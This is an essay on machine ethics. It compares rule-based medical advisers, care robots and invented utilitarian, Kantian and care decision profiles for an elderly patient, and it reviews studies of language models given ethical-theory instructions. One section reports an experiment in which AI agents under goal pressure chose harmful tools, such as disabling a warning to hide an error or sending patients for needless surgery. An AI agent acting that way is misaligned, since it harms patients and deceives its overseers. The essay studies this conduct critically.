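An ethicist supplied the right answers for four training cases. Each pair of scores gives trying again first, then accepting:

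| Why the patient refuses | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His religion forbids a life-saving antibiotic | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | −1, +2 | Accept |
| He believes false rumours about a drug that only eases symptoms | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | Accept |
| He has convinced himself that he no longer has cancer | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | Try again |
| He is resigned to living with a facial growth that simple surgery could remove | 0, 0 | +2, −2 | −1, +1 | Try again |

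A learning program then looked for a general rule that fitted all four answers. It worked with the differences between the two moves, which in the cancer case are 2 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. The part of the rule that favours trying again comes to this:

```
try again if the autonomy difference is at least −2
    and either the harm difference is at least 1
        or the benefit difference is at least 3
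```

A health worker should challenge a patient's refusal only if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or sacrifice a great benefit. A fully autonomous refusal gives an autonomy difference of −3, so the worker has to accept it whatever the other scores are.

There are 18 possible cases, because harm and benefit each have three levels and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous. The rule accepts the refusal in 11 of them, including nine where it does so solely because the refusal is fully autonomous. The most important input is therefore a judgement about the patient's mind, which a person has to make.

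Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that the method relies on ethicists' intuitions, which may be no more reliable than anyone else's. They also imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to benefit 10,000 shareholders. They argue that to forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. MedEthEx compares each duty with its own minimum, so the example would be a good objection only to a program that added up its scores.

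### From adviser to robot

In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) put a principle of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm and benefit at stake, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The robot recalculates its duty scores as time passes. It reminds the patient when the principle favours a reminder, and emails the doctor only once the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

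Unlike MedEthEx, the robot's principle does not consider whether a refusal is fully autonomous. Under it, the robot must challenge a refusal whenever accepting would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. MedEthEx would accept the religious patient's decision, but on this wording the robot would report him. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, by Anderson and Anderson, has the same gap in a later rule for notification, where a harm difference of 1 is enough whatever the autonomy score.

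Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) don't treat notifying the doctor as harmless. In their table of robot actions, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, reminding scores 0 on respect for autonomy, warning scores −1 and notifying scores −2. One defence of notifying is that a doctor who receives an email can still accept the refusal, so the patient loses nothing.

### A utilitarian profile

Suppose Nora, who is 78 and lives alone, refuses her evening heart tablet. The three profiles below are illustrations that nobody has built, and all their numbers are invented.

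```
UTILITARIAN
principle    keep the total expected cost as low as possible
input        p = the chance that missing the dose causes harm
costs        accept: 50p     remind: 20p + 1     notify: 5p + 3
allowed      the move with the lowest cost
forbidden    the other moves
thresholds   computed from the costs
repair       do whatever helps most now, then correct p and the costs
```

The harm is worth 50 points, so accepting the refusal costs 50p. A reminder works six times in ten. The other four times Nora still misses the dose, which leaves 20p, and the annoyance costs 1 point. A doctor persuades her nine times in ten, which leaves 5p, but the intrusion and the doctor's time cost 3 points. The verdict changes where two costs are equal:

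```
accept and remind:    50p = 20p + 1        30p = 1      p = 0.033
remind and notify:    20p + 1 = 5p + 3     15p = 2      p = 0.133
```

The robot accepts the refusal if p is below 0.033, reminds Nora if p is between 0.033 and 0.133, and notifies the doctor if p is higher. At a p of 0.1, accepting, reminding and notifying have disutilities of 5, 3 and 3.5, so the robot reminds her. At 0.3, the disutilities are 15, 7 and 4.5, so it notifies the doctor.

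These thresholds follow from the point values someone chose, whereas threshold deontologists have to choose and defend their cut-offs directly. If the harm were worth 100 points instead of 50, both thresholds would halve and the robot would notify the doctor at p = 0.1.

The file also assumes that reminders never lose their effect. Suppose that p is 0.1, the first reminder fails and another would be useless. The robot must now choose between accepting the refusal and notifying the doctor, which score equally at p = 0.067. Because p is above that, it calls the doctor, although the risk to Nora hasn't changed. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) instead simulates a similar case in which each further reminder takes another 0.1 off the resident's autonomy score. Reporting her scores −0.7, so the seventh follow-up is as bad for her autonomy as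 a report.

A better list of moves would include "remind, then notify if that fails". This costs 1 point for the reminder plus, four times in ten, the cost of notifying:

```
1 + 0.4 × (5p + 3) = 2p + 2.2
```

This total is lower than the 5p + 3 for notifying at once, at every level of risk. At p = 0.3, it is 2.8 rather than 4.5. If the dose can wait a few minutes, and the doctor is just as persuasive with people who have ignored a reminder, the robot should never start by calling the doctor. The original verdict at p = 0.3 holds only because the robot can choose just one move at a time under the file's rules.

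### A Kantian profile

The next profile doesn't run the universal-law test on Nora's refusal. It starts from principles that a Kantian might reach by such tests:

```
KANTIAN
principles   do not deceive her
             do not report her behind her back
             respect a refusal that she is competent to make
forbidden    hiding the tablet in her food, secret notification,
             pressing her after a competent refusal
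allowed      accepting, giving true information,
             open notification under a prior agreement
threshold    the one she agreed to: p of 0.2 or more
rule         if she is competent:
                 accept the refusal
                 if p is 0.2 or more: tell her, then notify the doctor
             if she is not competent:
                 tell her, then notify the doctor, as she agreed
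repair       admit any deception or secret report, correct the record,
             apologise, and ask whether the agreement still stands
```

At p = 0.1 the robot accepts Nora's refusal. At p = 0.3 it still doesn't press her to take the tablet, but it tells her it will notify the doctor and then does so. The 0.2 threshold comes from a conversation in which Nora said when she would want her doctor to know. Without that agreement, the robot would accept a competent refusal at any level of risk.

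Hooker and Kim would find this too strict. They argue that notification alone doesn't violate autonomy, because it doesn't stop the patient from doing anything she plans to do. She may prefer that nobody finds out, but on their account a preference isn't a plan of action. They require consent only when notification has further effects, for instance if a care home withdraws privileges from residents who miss their medicine. For the consent to be real, staff must check that the resident understands the policy and has realistic alternatives to agreeing.

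Practical reasons support the stricter rule. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) tested a medication aid with 53 participants, who rated it lower for autonomy, trust and dignity when it ran fully automatically. The paper recommends stronger confirmation for high-risk steps such as sharing data, and warns that such systems can mistake getting a medicine out for swallowing it. If Nora's robot can make the opposite mistake and miss a tablet she has taken, telling her before it notifies anyone gives her a chance to correct it.

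An agreement is easy to store. The rehabilitation robot designed by De Sanctis and colleagues already has a rule against sharing a patient's data without her consent, and it explains its refusal to whoever asked for the data. Competence is much harder to judge, and nearly all the difficulty in applying the Kantian profile lies there. The robot may wrongly class Nora as incompetent and report a decision that was hers to make, or it may fail to recognize that she is confused, record that it has respected her, and leave her without her medicine.

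MedEthEx's conditions for a fully autonomous refusal could guide the test, but applying them also takes judgement. In the facial growth case, the doctor is convinced that the patient is refusing because of depression. He may be right, but a doctor who finds a refusal foolish can easily take it as a symptom. A robot that learned from such doctors might respect only the refusals they agreed with. The programmer might also demand stronger proof of competence when more is at stake, which seems sensible, but then whether Nora's refusal counts would depend on the size of the risk. The profile was supposed to prevent that.

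### A care profile

The care profile starts with a question, and most of its verdicts depend on the answer:

```
CARE
principle    meet her needs as she experiences them, and keep her trust
first move   ask why she is refusing
then         if the tablet makes her ill:   accept for tonight, and offer to

ask the doctor about another one
             if something worries her:      talk about it, then ask once more
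             if she wants to be left alone: stop asking
             if her answer makes no sense:  call the person who knows her best
threshold    if p is 0.25 or more and nobody will see her tonight:
                 tell her, then call the doctor, whatever the answer
forbidden    deciding before asking, unless there is no time;
             leaving every problem to the same relative
repair       ask her tomorrow how it went, and change the plan
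```

Nora replies that the tablet makes her dizzy and that she nearly fell last week. At p = 0.1 the robot accepts her refusal for tonight and offers to ask the doctor about a different tablet. At p = 0.3 it calls the doctor this evening, because nobody else is due to see her. If her daughter were coming at nine, the robot could leave the conversation to the daughter.

A utilitarian has reason to ask as well, because the utilitarian file left out the harm that the tablet itself might do. Suppose that the dizziness costs 4 points each time Nora takes it. A successful reminder now has a cost too, and so does a successful call to the doctor:

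```
accept    50p
remind    20p + 1 + 0.6 × 4  =  20p + 3.4
notify     5p + 3 + 0.9 × 4  =   5p + 6.6
```

At p = 0.1 these come to 5, 5.4 and 7.1, so the utilitarian robot would also accept the refusal. At p = 0.3 it would still notify the doctor. The profile needed a step for finding out what was wrong to reach the better answer, but its principle could stay the same.

People who live and work in elder care seem to want something similar when a resident refuses therapy. According to *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), caregivers, therapists and relatives thought a robot should encourage the resident to go, but all the groups agreed that the resident's autonomy should come before care if the two conflicted. They might not say the same about a missed dose with a 30 percent chance of serious harm, and the threshold in the care profile exists for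 such cases. Unlike the utilitarian thresholds, this threshold doesn't follow from anything else in the file, so Nora and the people who look after her would have to set it together.

### If Nora is confused

In an otherwise identical case, Nora doesn't know what day it is, and when the robot asks why she won't take the tablet, her answer makes no sense.

Such a change can make the same act right or wrong. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) gives the example of an elderly person who opens a drawer of sharp knives. A carer should not normally restrain her, but might have a duty to do so if doctors had diagnosed severe suicidal tendencies. If she has dementia but is well enough to live at home, even a warning could be inappropriate.

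The utilitarian profile has no field for confusion, so confusion affects the verdict only by changing the numbers. Suppose reminders now work only three times in ten because Nora forgets them. The cost of reminding her is then 35p + 1, and all three options have the same cost at p = 0.067. Accepting her refusal has the lowest cost below that point and notifying the doctor has the lowest cost above it, so reminding her is never the single best option. At p = 0.1, the costs are 5 for accepting, 4.5 for reminding and 3.5 for notifying, so the robot notifies the doctor.

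In the Kantian profile, the competence field changes from yes to no, so the robot notifies the doctor at either level of risk. It still has to tell Nora, though she may not understand, and it still can't hide the tablet in her food. If she had become confused before anyone asked for her agreement, the file would contain no instruction for this case. Hooker and Kim's account would fill the gap, since they hold that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent reason doesn't violate autonomy.

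The care robot calls Nora's daughter, who knows how her mother behaves on bad evenings. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) supports making such calls, but sparingly. Ten participants stressed that a carer sometimes needs to be involved when a person with dementia is disoriented. Seven suggested that whether a household keeps such a system depends strongly on how well the carer tolerates it. If the robot called every night, the daughter might soon unplug it, and Nora would then have no help.

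The table shows each verdict with its reason, using the original costs for the first two rows:

| Case | Utilitarian | Kantian | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-headed, p = 0.1 | Remind: lowest cost | Accept: she is competent, and the risk is below 0.2 | Accept for tonight: the tablet makes her dizzy |
| Clear-headed, p = 0.3 | **Notify the doctor**: lowest cost | **Notify the doctor**: she agreed to this at 0.2 or more | **Notify the doctor**: nobody will see her tonight |
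| Confused, p = 0.1 | Notify the doctor: reminders rarely work | Notify the doctor: she agreed to this if she wasn't competent | Call her daughter, who knows her best |
| Confused, p = 0.3 | **Notify the doctor**: lowest cost | **Notify the doctor**: she agreed to this if she wasn't competent | **Notify the doctor**: nobody will see her tonight |
| Repair | Help her now, then correct the figures | Admit the wrong, apologise and review the agreement | Ask her how it went and change the plan |

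In the rows with bold verdicts, the robot notifies the doctor under all three profiles, but for a different reason under each. In the first row, it accepts the refusal under both the Kantian and care profiles. It finds out about the dizziness only under the care profile, so under the Kantian profile it will presumably offer Nora the same tablet the next day.

Machines can also agree because something they share determines the outcome. Ramanayake and Nallur gave four simulated robots different characters, which varied in the priority they gave to autonomy, wellbeing and risk. All four behaved identically in three of the six test cases, two involving insulin and one involving blood pressure medicine after two missed doses. In those cases, the robots' shared expert opinions, which came from a single elder-care practitioner, supported the built-in rule to report the resident, so their characters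 made no difference.

Nora's three profiles share no such rule, and small changes to the clear-headed case at p = 0.3 would make their decisions differ. If the penalty for an evening call were 6 points instead of 3, the total penalty would be 7.5 for notifying and 7 for reminding, so the utilitarian robot would remind her. If she had never made the agreement, the Kantian robot would accept her refusal. If her daughter were due at nine, the care robot could wait for the daughter to arrive.

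## Profiles given to language models as instructions

A care home could also write Nora's three profiles as paragraphs of ordinary English and give them to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The Kantian paragraph might read:

```
Reason as a Kantian. Never deceive Nora or report on her behind her back.
If she is competent to refuse her tablet, respect her refusal. She has agreed
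that you may call her doctor, after telling her, if the risk of harm from a
missed dose is 20 percent or more, or if she is too confused to decide.
```

Developers usually put such text in the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before anything the user writes.

Giving the profile to a language model as instructions removes two limitations of rule engines. Somebody had to fill in the competence field before the Kantian file could produce a verdict, whereas a language model can assess from Nora's reply whether she sounds confused. It can also suggest an action that nobody listed, such as asking the doctor about a tablet that doesn't make her dizzy.

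But the care home loses any guarantee that the model will follow the profile. Drechsler and Plump's program always gives the same verdict for the same table and inputs. A language model's answer depends on its training and the wording of the question as well as the paragraph about Kant. The model may respect Nora's refusal on Monday and call the doctor on Tuesday. Its explanation may not reveal why. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) cites earlier research finding that a model's stated reasoning often just rationalises its answer.

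Researchers therefore have to measure how models respond to such instructions. Most of the models they have tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may follow the instructions more reliably.

### What the instructions ask for

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed instructions for five theories in *OMIT the Action*: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, Noddings's care ethics, Aristotle's virtue ethics (doing what a person of good character would do) and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism (doing what one could justify to everyone affected). Each instruction tells the model to reason strictly within one theory, describes that theory's test, and forbids the model to use the other theories' considerations as primary reasons. The model must answer yes or no and may not abstain.

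The Kantian instruction spells out the universal-law and humanity tests, which Genet could only name. But the model still has to formulate the maxim and decide what would make it impossible to will. The instruction also forbids appeals to consequences, which makes the practical reading of Kant hard to apply. To test Karli's false promise, the model has to predict whether it would still bring in money if everybody made such promises. A model that follows this ban literally might skip that step because it looks like utilitarian reasoning.

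The care instruction uses Noddings's terms, the one-caring and the cared-for, and directs the model to concrete relationships and dependencies. But the model gets only a short dilemma, can't question the people in it, and must answer yes or no. Like a profile with only two moves, this format doesn't allow an answer like Amy's.

The contractualist instruction is the longest. It includes warnings, such as one against siding with whichever party the question's wording emphasises. These warnings seem to have been added to fix problems in an earlier draft, which suggests that a profile written in English also needs debugging.

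Lee and colleagues gave these instructions to only one model, GPT-4.1 mini, and used its answers to find difficult dilemmas for testing other models. Each dilemma had two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver to decide, and the model has to say whether the driver should ask the friend to kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model has to say whether the driver should stop the friend. Anyone who thinks the deer should die quickly will answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

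In 256 of the 657 dilemmas, the model gave the same pair of answers under all five instructions. In 218, it consistently favoured one outcome across both versions under at least one theory, and consistently favoured the opposite outcome under another. The utilitarian and Kantian instructions conflicted in 166 of those 218 dilemmas, the Kantian and care instructions in 75, and the Kantian and virtue instructions in 30. The instructions clearly change the model's answers, but this doesn't show that the Kantian answers are the ones Kant's theory requires, and Lee and colleagues warn against treating the five perspectives as authoritative.

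Their method also assumes that a consistent thinker will prefer the same outcome in both versions. This is true of a utilitarian, but a person with a side constraint against lying won't tell a lie herself and may have no duty to stop a colleague from telling one. She could answer no both times without contradicting herself. Lee and colleagues exclude such answers when they look for conflicts between theories, and call them omission bias when they come from a model without a theory.

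Without theory instructions, the share of double noes on the 218 dilemmas ranged across eight models from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B. One attempted remedy was to have the models state a general moral principle and then apply it, which is a little like having them write their own one-line profiles. This lowered the average share from 30 to 21 percent, but simply asking the models to think step by step lowered it more, to 14 percent. Stating a principle reduced double noes from 11 to 1 percent in the larger Llama 3.1 model but raised them from 49 to 90 percent in the smaller one.

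Mentioning a principle also did not mean that a model applied it consistently. Lee and colleagues examined the step-by-step reasoning in cases where a model had previously answered no twice. A theory or a standard principle of medical ethics appeared in 38 percent of the cases where the model's answers became consistent, and in 44 percent of those where it switched to answering yes twice.

### One theory or several

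Huang and colleagues tested whether confining a model to one theory improves its judgements. They gave 100 moral scenarios to six OpenAI models. In some conditions, the model worked through four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgement. In others it answered in its own way. Huang and colleagues also varied whether the model could draw on any theory or had to keep to one. They ran the single-theory conditions with five theories, including Kantian ethics and act utilitarianism but not care ethics, and averaged the results. The models' accuracy was:

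| | Any theory | One theory |
|---|---|---|
| Four set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| No set steps | 53.8% | 54.0% |

The steps helped only when the model could mix theories. One reason may be that the third step is to consider multiple perspectives, which is hard to do under an instruction to use only one theory.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the human judgements recorded in the datasets. That is a reasonable target for a company that wants its chatbot to share ordinary moral opinions, and the result gives such a company a good reason not to impose a single theory. But it is a poor measure of fidelity to a theory. For example, another of the five theories, David Gauthier's contractarianism, bases morality on the rules that self-interested people would agree to in a bargain. A faithful follower of Gauthier might see no duty to people who have nothing to bargain with, and most people would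 disagree. A model could therefore lose points for following its instructions well. The averages can't show whether the models became more faithful or just more confused.

When the models could choose, they rarely stuck to one theory. Huang and colleagues had another model divide 100 points among the five theories at each step, and in three models the leading theory changed from one step to the next more than half the time. But the leading theory received only about 24 to 29 points on average, and an even split would have given it 20, so many of these changes may have been slight shifts in emphasis.

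### Care ethics in a single sentence

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) paired each of four lists of values with each of eight ethical theories, including care ethics, and tested all 32 combinations on two models. The combination of care ethics with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, which includes benevolence, security and achievement, had the highest average accuracy, at 62.7 percent. A different list combined with deontology reached 62.3 percent, so the small lead for care ethics may be due to chance.

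They then compared the winning combination with other prompts on twelve models and four datasets. The baseline prompt asked only for a verdict. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first, without any theory, raised accuracy by 3.6 points. With Schwartz's values and care ethics added, the gain was 3.7 points. A "first principles" prompt raised accuracy by 7.3 points. It mentions no ethical theory and tells the model to break the scenario into basic truths and draw a conclusion from them.

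The first-principles template printed in the appendix has a slot for the correct answer, which would make the test worthless if the models had been given that answer. The slot is probably a copying error, because Chakraborty and colleagues write that the models had to work out the answer themselves, and accuracies between 54 and 79 percent would be strangely low for models that already had it.

The care part of the prompt is a one-sentence definition that begins "Prioritizes empathy, relationships, and contextual responsibility". It doesn't instruct the model to ask the person anything or check whether the help was welcome. Chakraborty and colleagues print six sample answers to this prompt, and in five of them the ethical argument comes from a different theory. In one dilemma, a doctor has a single organ for transplant and two patients, a child and a famous scientist. The model's answer,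 labelled as care ethics, is to save the scientist, on the grounds that a utilitarian would save the person who could contribute most to society. This matched the answer key, so it counted as a success for the care prompt.

The prompt did sometimes make a difference. On a dataset about duties and rules, eight of the twelve models scored lower when prompted with values and care ethics than with plain reasoning. The lower scores could mean that the instruction worked, since a model that considers relationships might well do worse on such a test. They could also mean that the longer prompt distracted the models.

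### Theories in the instructions of agents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, studied agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each simulated agent had a goal, strong pressure to achieve it and six tools, three compliant and three harmful. One tool of each type ended the task. The harmful actions included disabling a warning to cover up an error and referring patients for needlessly expensive surgery. A second model simulated the consequences of each step. The researchers then varied the instructions:

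| Instructions | Runs that ended in a harmful action |
|---|---|
| Explicit goal, no theory | 70.3% |
| Utilitarian framing added | 98.7% |
| Virtue ethics framing added | 92.9% |
| Deontological framing added | 65.6% |
| Agent told that it bears responsibility | 57.6% |
| Goal left implicit | 44.2% |

Wang and colleagues sum up the utilitarian framing as maximising overall benefit. A utilitarian who counted the patients would not send them for needless surgery, so the agents more likely took "benefit" as a reason to finish the task than as an order to work out everybody's welfare. The figures may therefore not show that utilitarianism makes agents dangerous and that Kantian ethics makes them a little safer. A fairer test would have listed the people affected and required the agent to estimate the effect on each of them.

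Wang and colleagues describe the deontological framing as rule-based ethics, but following established rules is different from applying Kant's test. A Kantian would reject a hospital policy of deceiving patients, however long it had been in force, while an agent that simply obeyed rules would follow it. The experiment could hardly reveal this difference, because the harmful actions were by design the ones that violated the constraints. Instructing the agent to follow the rules therefore came close to telling it which tools to avoid, yet about two runs in three still ended with a harmful action.

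The improvement of 4.7 points is also small, and could easily be due to chance if each condition had 400 runs, as each model did in the main test. Telling the agent that it was responsible for the outcome reduced harmful endings by 12.7 points, and leaving the goal implicit reduced them by 26.1. Neither change mentioned an ethical theory. An enforcer like De Sanctis and colleagues' could have blocked the three harmful tools regardless of the prompt, if someone had identified them as harmful beforehand.

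### Rules, reasons and virtues

A longer and more thoughtful instruction might work better than a bare order. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, tested this in more than 600 simulated group conversations, in Japanese and English, with four models. In each conversation, ten agents running on the same model talked for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. The agents received one of four instructions:

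- **None:** only the information that they belonged to the group.
- **Rules:** four short orders, such as not to pressure other members.
- **Reasons:** similar rules with an explanation for each, for example that a group loses vital information when minorities choose silence.
- **Virtue:** a description of the agent as a thoughtful, empathetic person who should trust its own ethical judgement.

None of these is a Kantian, utilitarian or care profile, though the reason about lost information would appeal to a utilitarian.

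Fukui's main measure was a "dissociation index", meant to measure the gap between an agent's private reasoning and its public behaviour. In Llama 3.3 in Japanese, the bare rules raised the index and the version with reasons lowered it again. This did not happen in Llama in English or in the other three models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the version with reasons produced the highest scores and the virtue description the lowest. The best form of instruction, if there is one, seems to depend on the model and even the language.

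The index is questionable. It rises when agents produce more private monologue, more protective content or less sexual content, so an agent that merely obeyed the rule against sexual references would seem more dissociated. The "none" condition also included ethical guidance, because every agent received a separate block of alignment instructions. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding more instructions to agents that already had many.

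Fukui also measured how much of the instruction's wording the agents repeated, and counted phrases that suggest deliberation, such as "another option would be". GPT-4o mini generally repeated the most wording and used the fewest of these phrases. In English it averaged 4, against about 44 for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet wrote two and a half times as much, but it still used about four times as many of these phrases for the same amount of text. Counting phrases is a crude way to measure deliberation, but a programmer who checked a Kantian profile by searching the answers for "maxim" and "autonomy" could easily approve a model that was only repeating its instructions.

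According to Fukui, AI companies also assume that more sophisticated ethical instructions lead to better behaviour. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The 2025 version combines behavioural guidelines, values and defaults. Fukui tested only short instructions in a prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the Model Spec works.

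### Following a theory or agreeing with it

A model can name a theory and reach a verdict that fits it without having used the theory. *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE* (Migliarini, Memon and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 30 short scenarios. Each model chose which of three theories best applied (utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics), judged whether the act was acceptable under that theory, and gave a brief explanation. Three professors with expertise in ethics answered the same questions.

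On average, 73.3 percent of the models chose the most popular theory for a scenario, and 86.7 percent gave the more popular verdict. These figures measure agreement among the models, not agreement with the professors. They also have high minimums, because with 16 models the most popular of three theories must get at least 37.5 percent, and the more popular of two verdicts at least half.

The models agreed with the professors on some points but not others. In one scenario, a person helps a postal clerk hand out queue numbers after the system fails. Everyone found the act acceptable, but the models most often chose utilitarianism (7 of 16), while two of the three professors chose virtue ethics. In another, someone finds a wallet containing €1,000 and no identification and hands it to the police. All 16 models approved, but only two of the professors did. With only three professors, one unusual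 opinion changes the result a great deal, and because they disagreed with each other, there is no single expert answer for the models to match.

In the most revealing scenario, a freelancer illegally downloads expensive software to finish an urgent job. Only 6 of the 16 models chose the most popular theory, the lowest number possible, yet 15 rejected the act. Deontology and utilitarianism may both forbid it, in which case the models could have reasoned correctly from different theories. Or they may have judged the act first and chosen a theory afterwards. Migliarini and colleagues checked 180 explanations by hand and found that over 90 percent supported the chosen theory, but an explanation that a model made up after judging the act could also pass that check.

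To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need pairs of cases that differ in one fact, where the theory determines whether the verdict should change. Nora's profiles provide some, if the costs in the utilitarian file stay the same:

| What changes | Utilitarian verdict | Kantian verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The risk rises from 5 to 15 percent | Changes from "remind" to "notify" | Stays at "accept" |
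| Nora becomes confused, at a risk of 10 percent | Stays at "remind" | Changes from "accept" to "notify" |
| Somebody rewords the question | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A rule engine passes this test whenever its inputs are right. A language model's answers can vary, so it would have to take the test many times and be scored on how often it complied with each profile. Even a perfect score would show only that its verdicts matched the theory in the cases tested. The model might be responding to how calm Nora sounds rather than to whether she understands the risk, and it could then give the wrong verdict when she is calm but confused.

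If the care home found that the model ignored Nora's agreement on one evening in fifty, it could use the model only to fill in the fields and leave the verdict to a rule engine. The engine would uphold every refusal classed as competent, but that classification would still come from the model.

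## What a theory loses when it becomes a profile

Suppose the care home's language model filled in every field correctly, and every evening the engine returned the verdict a careful Kantian would have reached. This sets aside the practical problem of deciding whether Nora is competent. A philosopher could still deny that the file contained Kant's ethics, because it might leave out the reasons behind the verdicts or the judgement people need to apply a principle.

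### Same verdicts, different reasons

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper is honest because a good reputation brings in customers, so Kant says that he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. An inspector who had only the till receipts could not tell him from a shopkeeper who was honest because cheating is wrong.

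The same worry applies to profiles:

1. A moral theory states which acts are right and explains what makes them right.
2. Two theories can agree about which acts are right and disagree about the explanation.
3. A profile that stores only a way of reaching verdicts could represent either theory.
4. Such a profile therefore leaves out part of each theory.

The agreement in premise 2 can go very far. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that, for almost any theory that doesn't judge acts by their consequences, somebody can reproduce its verdicts by ranking outcomes in a suitable way. Philosophers call this "consequentialising" the theory. Take the hospital chatbot that could prevent five deceptions by telling one lie. Two quite different files would stop it:

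```
FILE A   reject any move in which the agent lies now

FILE B   choose the move with the best outcome
         rank every outcome in which the agent lies now
         below every outcome in which it does not
```

Neither file allows the chatbot to lie when it has an honest move, no matter how many deceptions the lie would prevent. Without the word "now", file B could rank one lie today above two lies tomorrow, and the chatbot would then lie today to avoid lying later.

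Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that this method has limits. On his definition, a consequentialist theory must give everybody the same ranking of outcomes. File B doesn't, because it ranks the chatbot's own lies last for the chatbot and another person's lies last for that person. A consequentialist theory must also permit at least one move in every situation. File A breaks this condition when every available move is a lie, because it rejects them all. No ranking can copy file A then, since a ranking always has something at the top.

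Brown's limits matter to philosophers asking whether consequentialism is a distinct view, but they are less help to someone reading a profile, because a programmer writing for one machine can use any ranking she likes. Given only a table of moves and verdicts, a reader often couldn't tell whether a Kantian or a consequentialist with an unusual ranking had written it.

Patients need the right verdict, but they also ask for the reasons behind it. If a woman whom the clinic cheated asked why the chatbot hadn't scared her away with a lie, the only explanation in file B would be that the chatbot's own lies rank lowest. A Kantian would want to tell her that a lie would have taken the decision about the clinic away from her. Reasons also affect later behavior. If the shopkeeper opens a stall at an airport, where hardly anybody buys from him twice, he loses his reason for honesty and may raise his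 prices.

### Writing the reasons into the file

A programmer can reply by storing the reasons too. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) describe a design that does this in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. They object to "flattening", their term for the way most AI agents merge the pursuit of their goals and their moral limits into one opaque policy. This complaint differs from the one about verdicts, but a separate, readable store of reasons would help with both.

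GRACE has a moral module, which works out what types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which can be almost any existing AI agent, then picks a concrete action of a permitted type, and a guard blocks the action if it doesn't fit. A moral advisor, who may be a person or a committee, corrects the system when it goes wrong. The rules in the moral module link a fact to the type of action that it favours, and some rules outrank others. For an AI therapist, the list might begin:

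```
information is private      →  protect it
patient states a wish       →  follow it     (outranks protecting information)
```

A patient then writes that she is going to the park and will hurt herself. Her location is private, so the system protects it and does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable, and the system adds a rule:

```
harm is foreseeable         →  report it     (outranks protecting information)
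```

Because the correction includes a reason, it applies to other cases of foreseeable harm. An auditor can also see which fact led to a report, which they couldn't learn from a table of verdicts alone.

In the next case, the patient sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. One rule now favours following her wish, another favours reporting the harm, and neither outranks the other. The moral module permits both, so the decision-making module chooses. It may estimate how likely she is to hurt herself, but it may also consider which action better serves its own goal. The module that GRACE was designed to keep separate from moral reasoning therefore decides the hardest moral question in the example. The advisor could add a ranking, but only if someone thinks of the case beforehand.

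The recorded reasons also stop short of a theory. A Kantian and a utilitarian could both write "patient states a wish → follow it". Jahn and colleagues count this as an advantage, since people can agree on reasons without agreeing on a single ethical truth. A profile of a particular theory would need another field:

```
KANTIAN       follow her wish   because: she has authority over her own life
UTILITARIAN   follow her wish   because: she is usually happier if she gets it
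```

Suppose the patient asks that her sister never see the therapy notes, and then dies. Honoring the request can no longer make her happier, but a Kantian may think she still has authority over the notes. The advisor would need the "because" field to decide what the file should say about the dead. But the engine would ignore that field unless someone wrote more rules that used it.

### Acting on a reason

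A machine can record a reason without acting on it, at least in the sense that interested Kant. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have used this point against autonomous weapons. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a reply to them, summarises their claim that deploying such weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, because the weapons cannot act for the right reasons. Purves and his co-authors compare them with a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of hatred. Most people would rather not send him to war. All three accept that this objection can be outweighed, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

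*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers fall short of the ideal too. It argues that a weapon that can't act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. The same could hold in a care home, where a robot can't ignore Nora out of spite, as a tired nurse may.

In a weaker sense, an engine does act on its reasons. If somebody deletes the rule about foreseeable harm, the AI therapist stops reporting such harm, so the rule affected its behavior. A language model that explains its verdict afterwards may not meet even this standard, because the reasons it gives may not have affected the verdict. But the engine doesn't understand why harm matters, and adding another rule wouldn't change that. Jahn and colleagues don't claim that it understands. They treat the agent *as if* it were a moral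 agent and leave open whether it is one.

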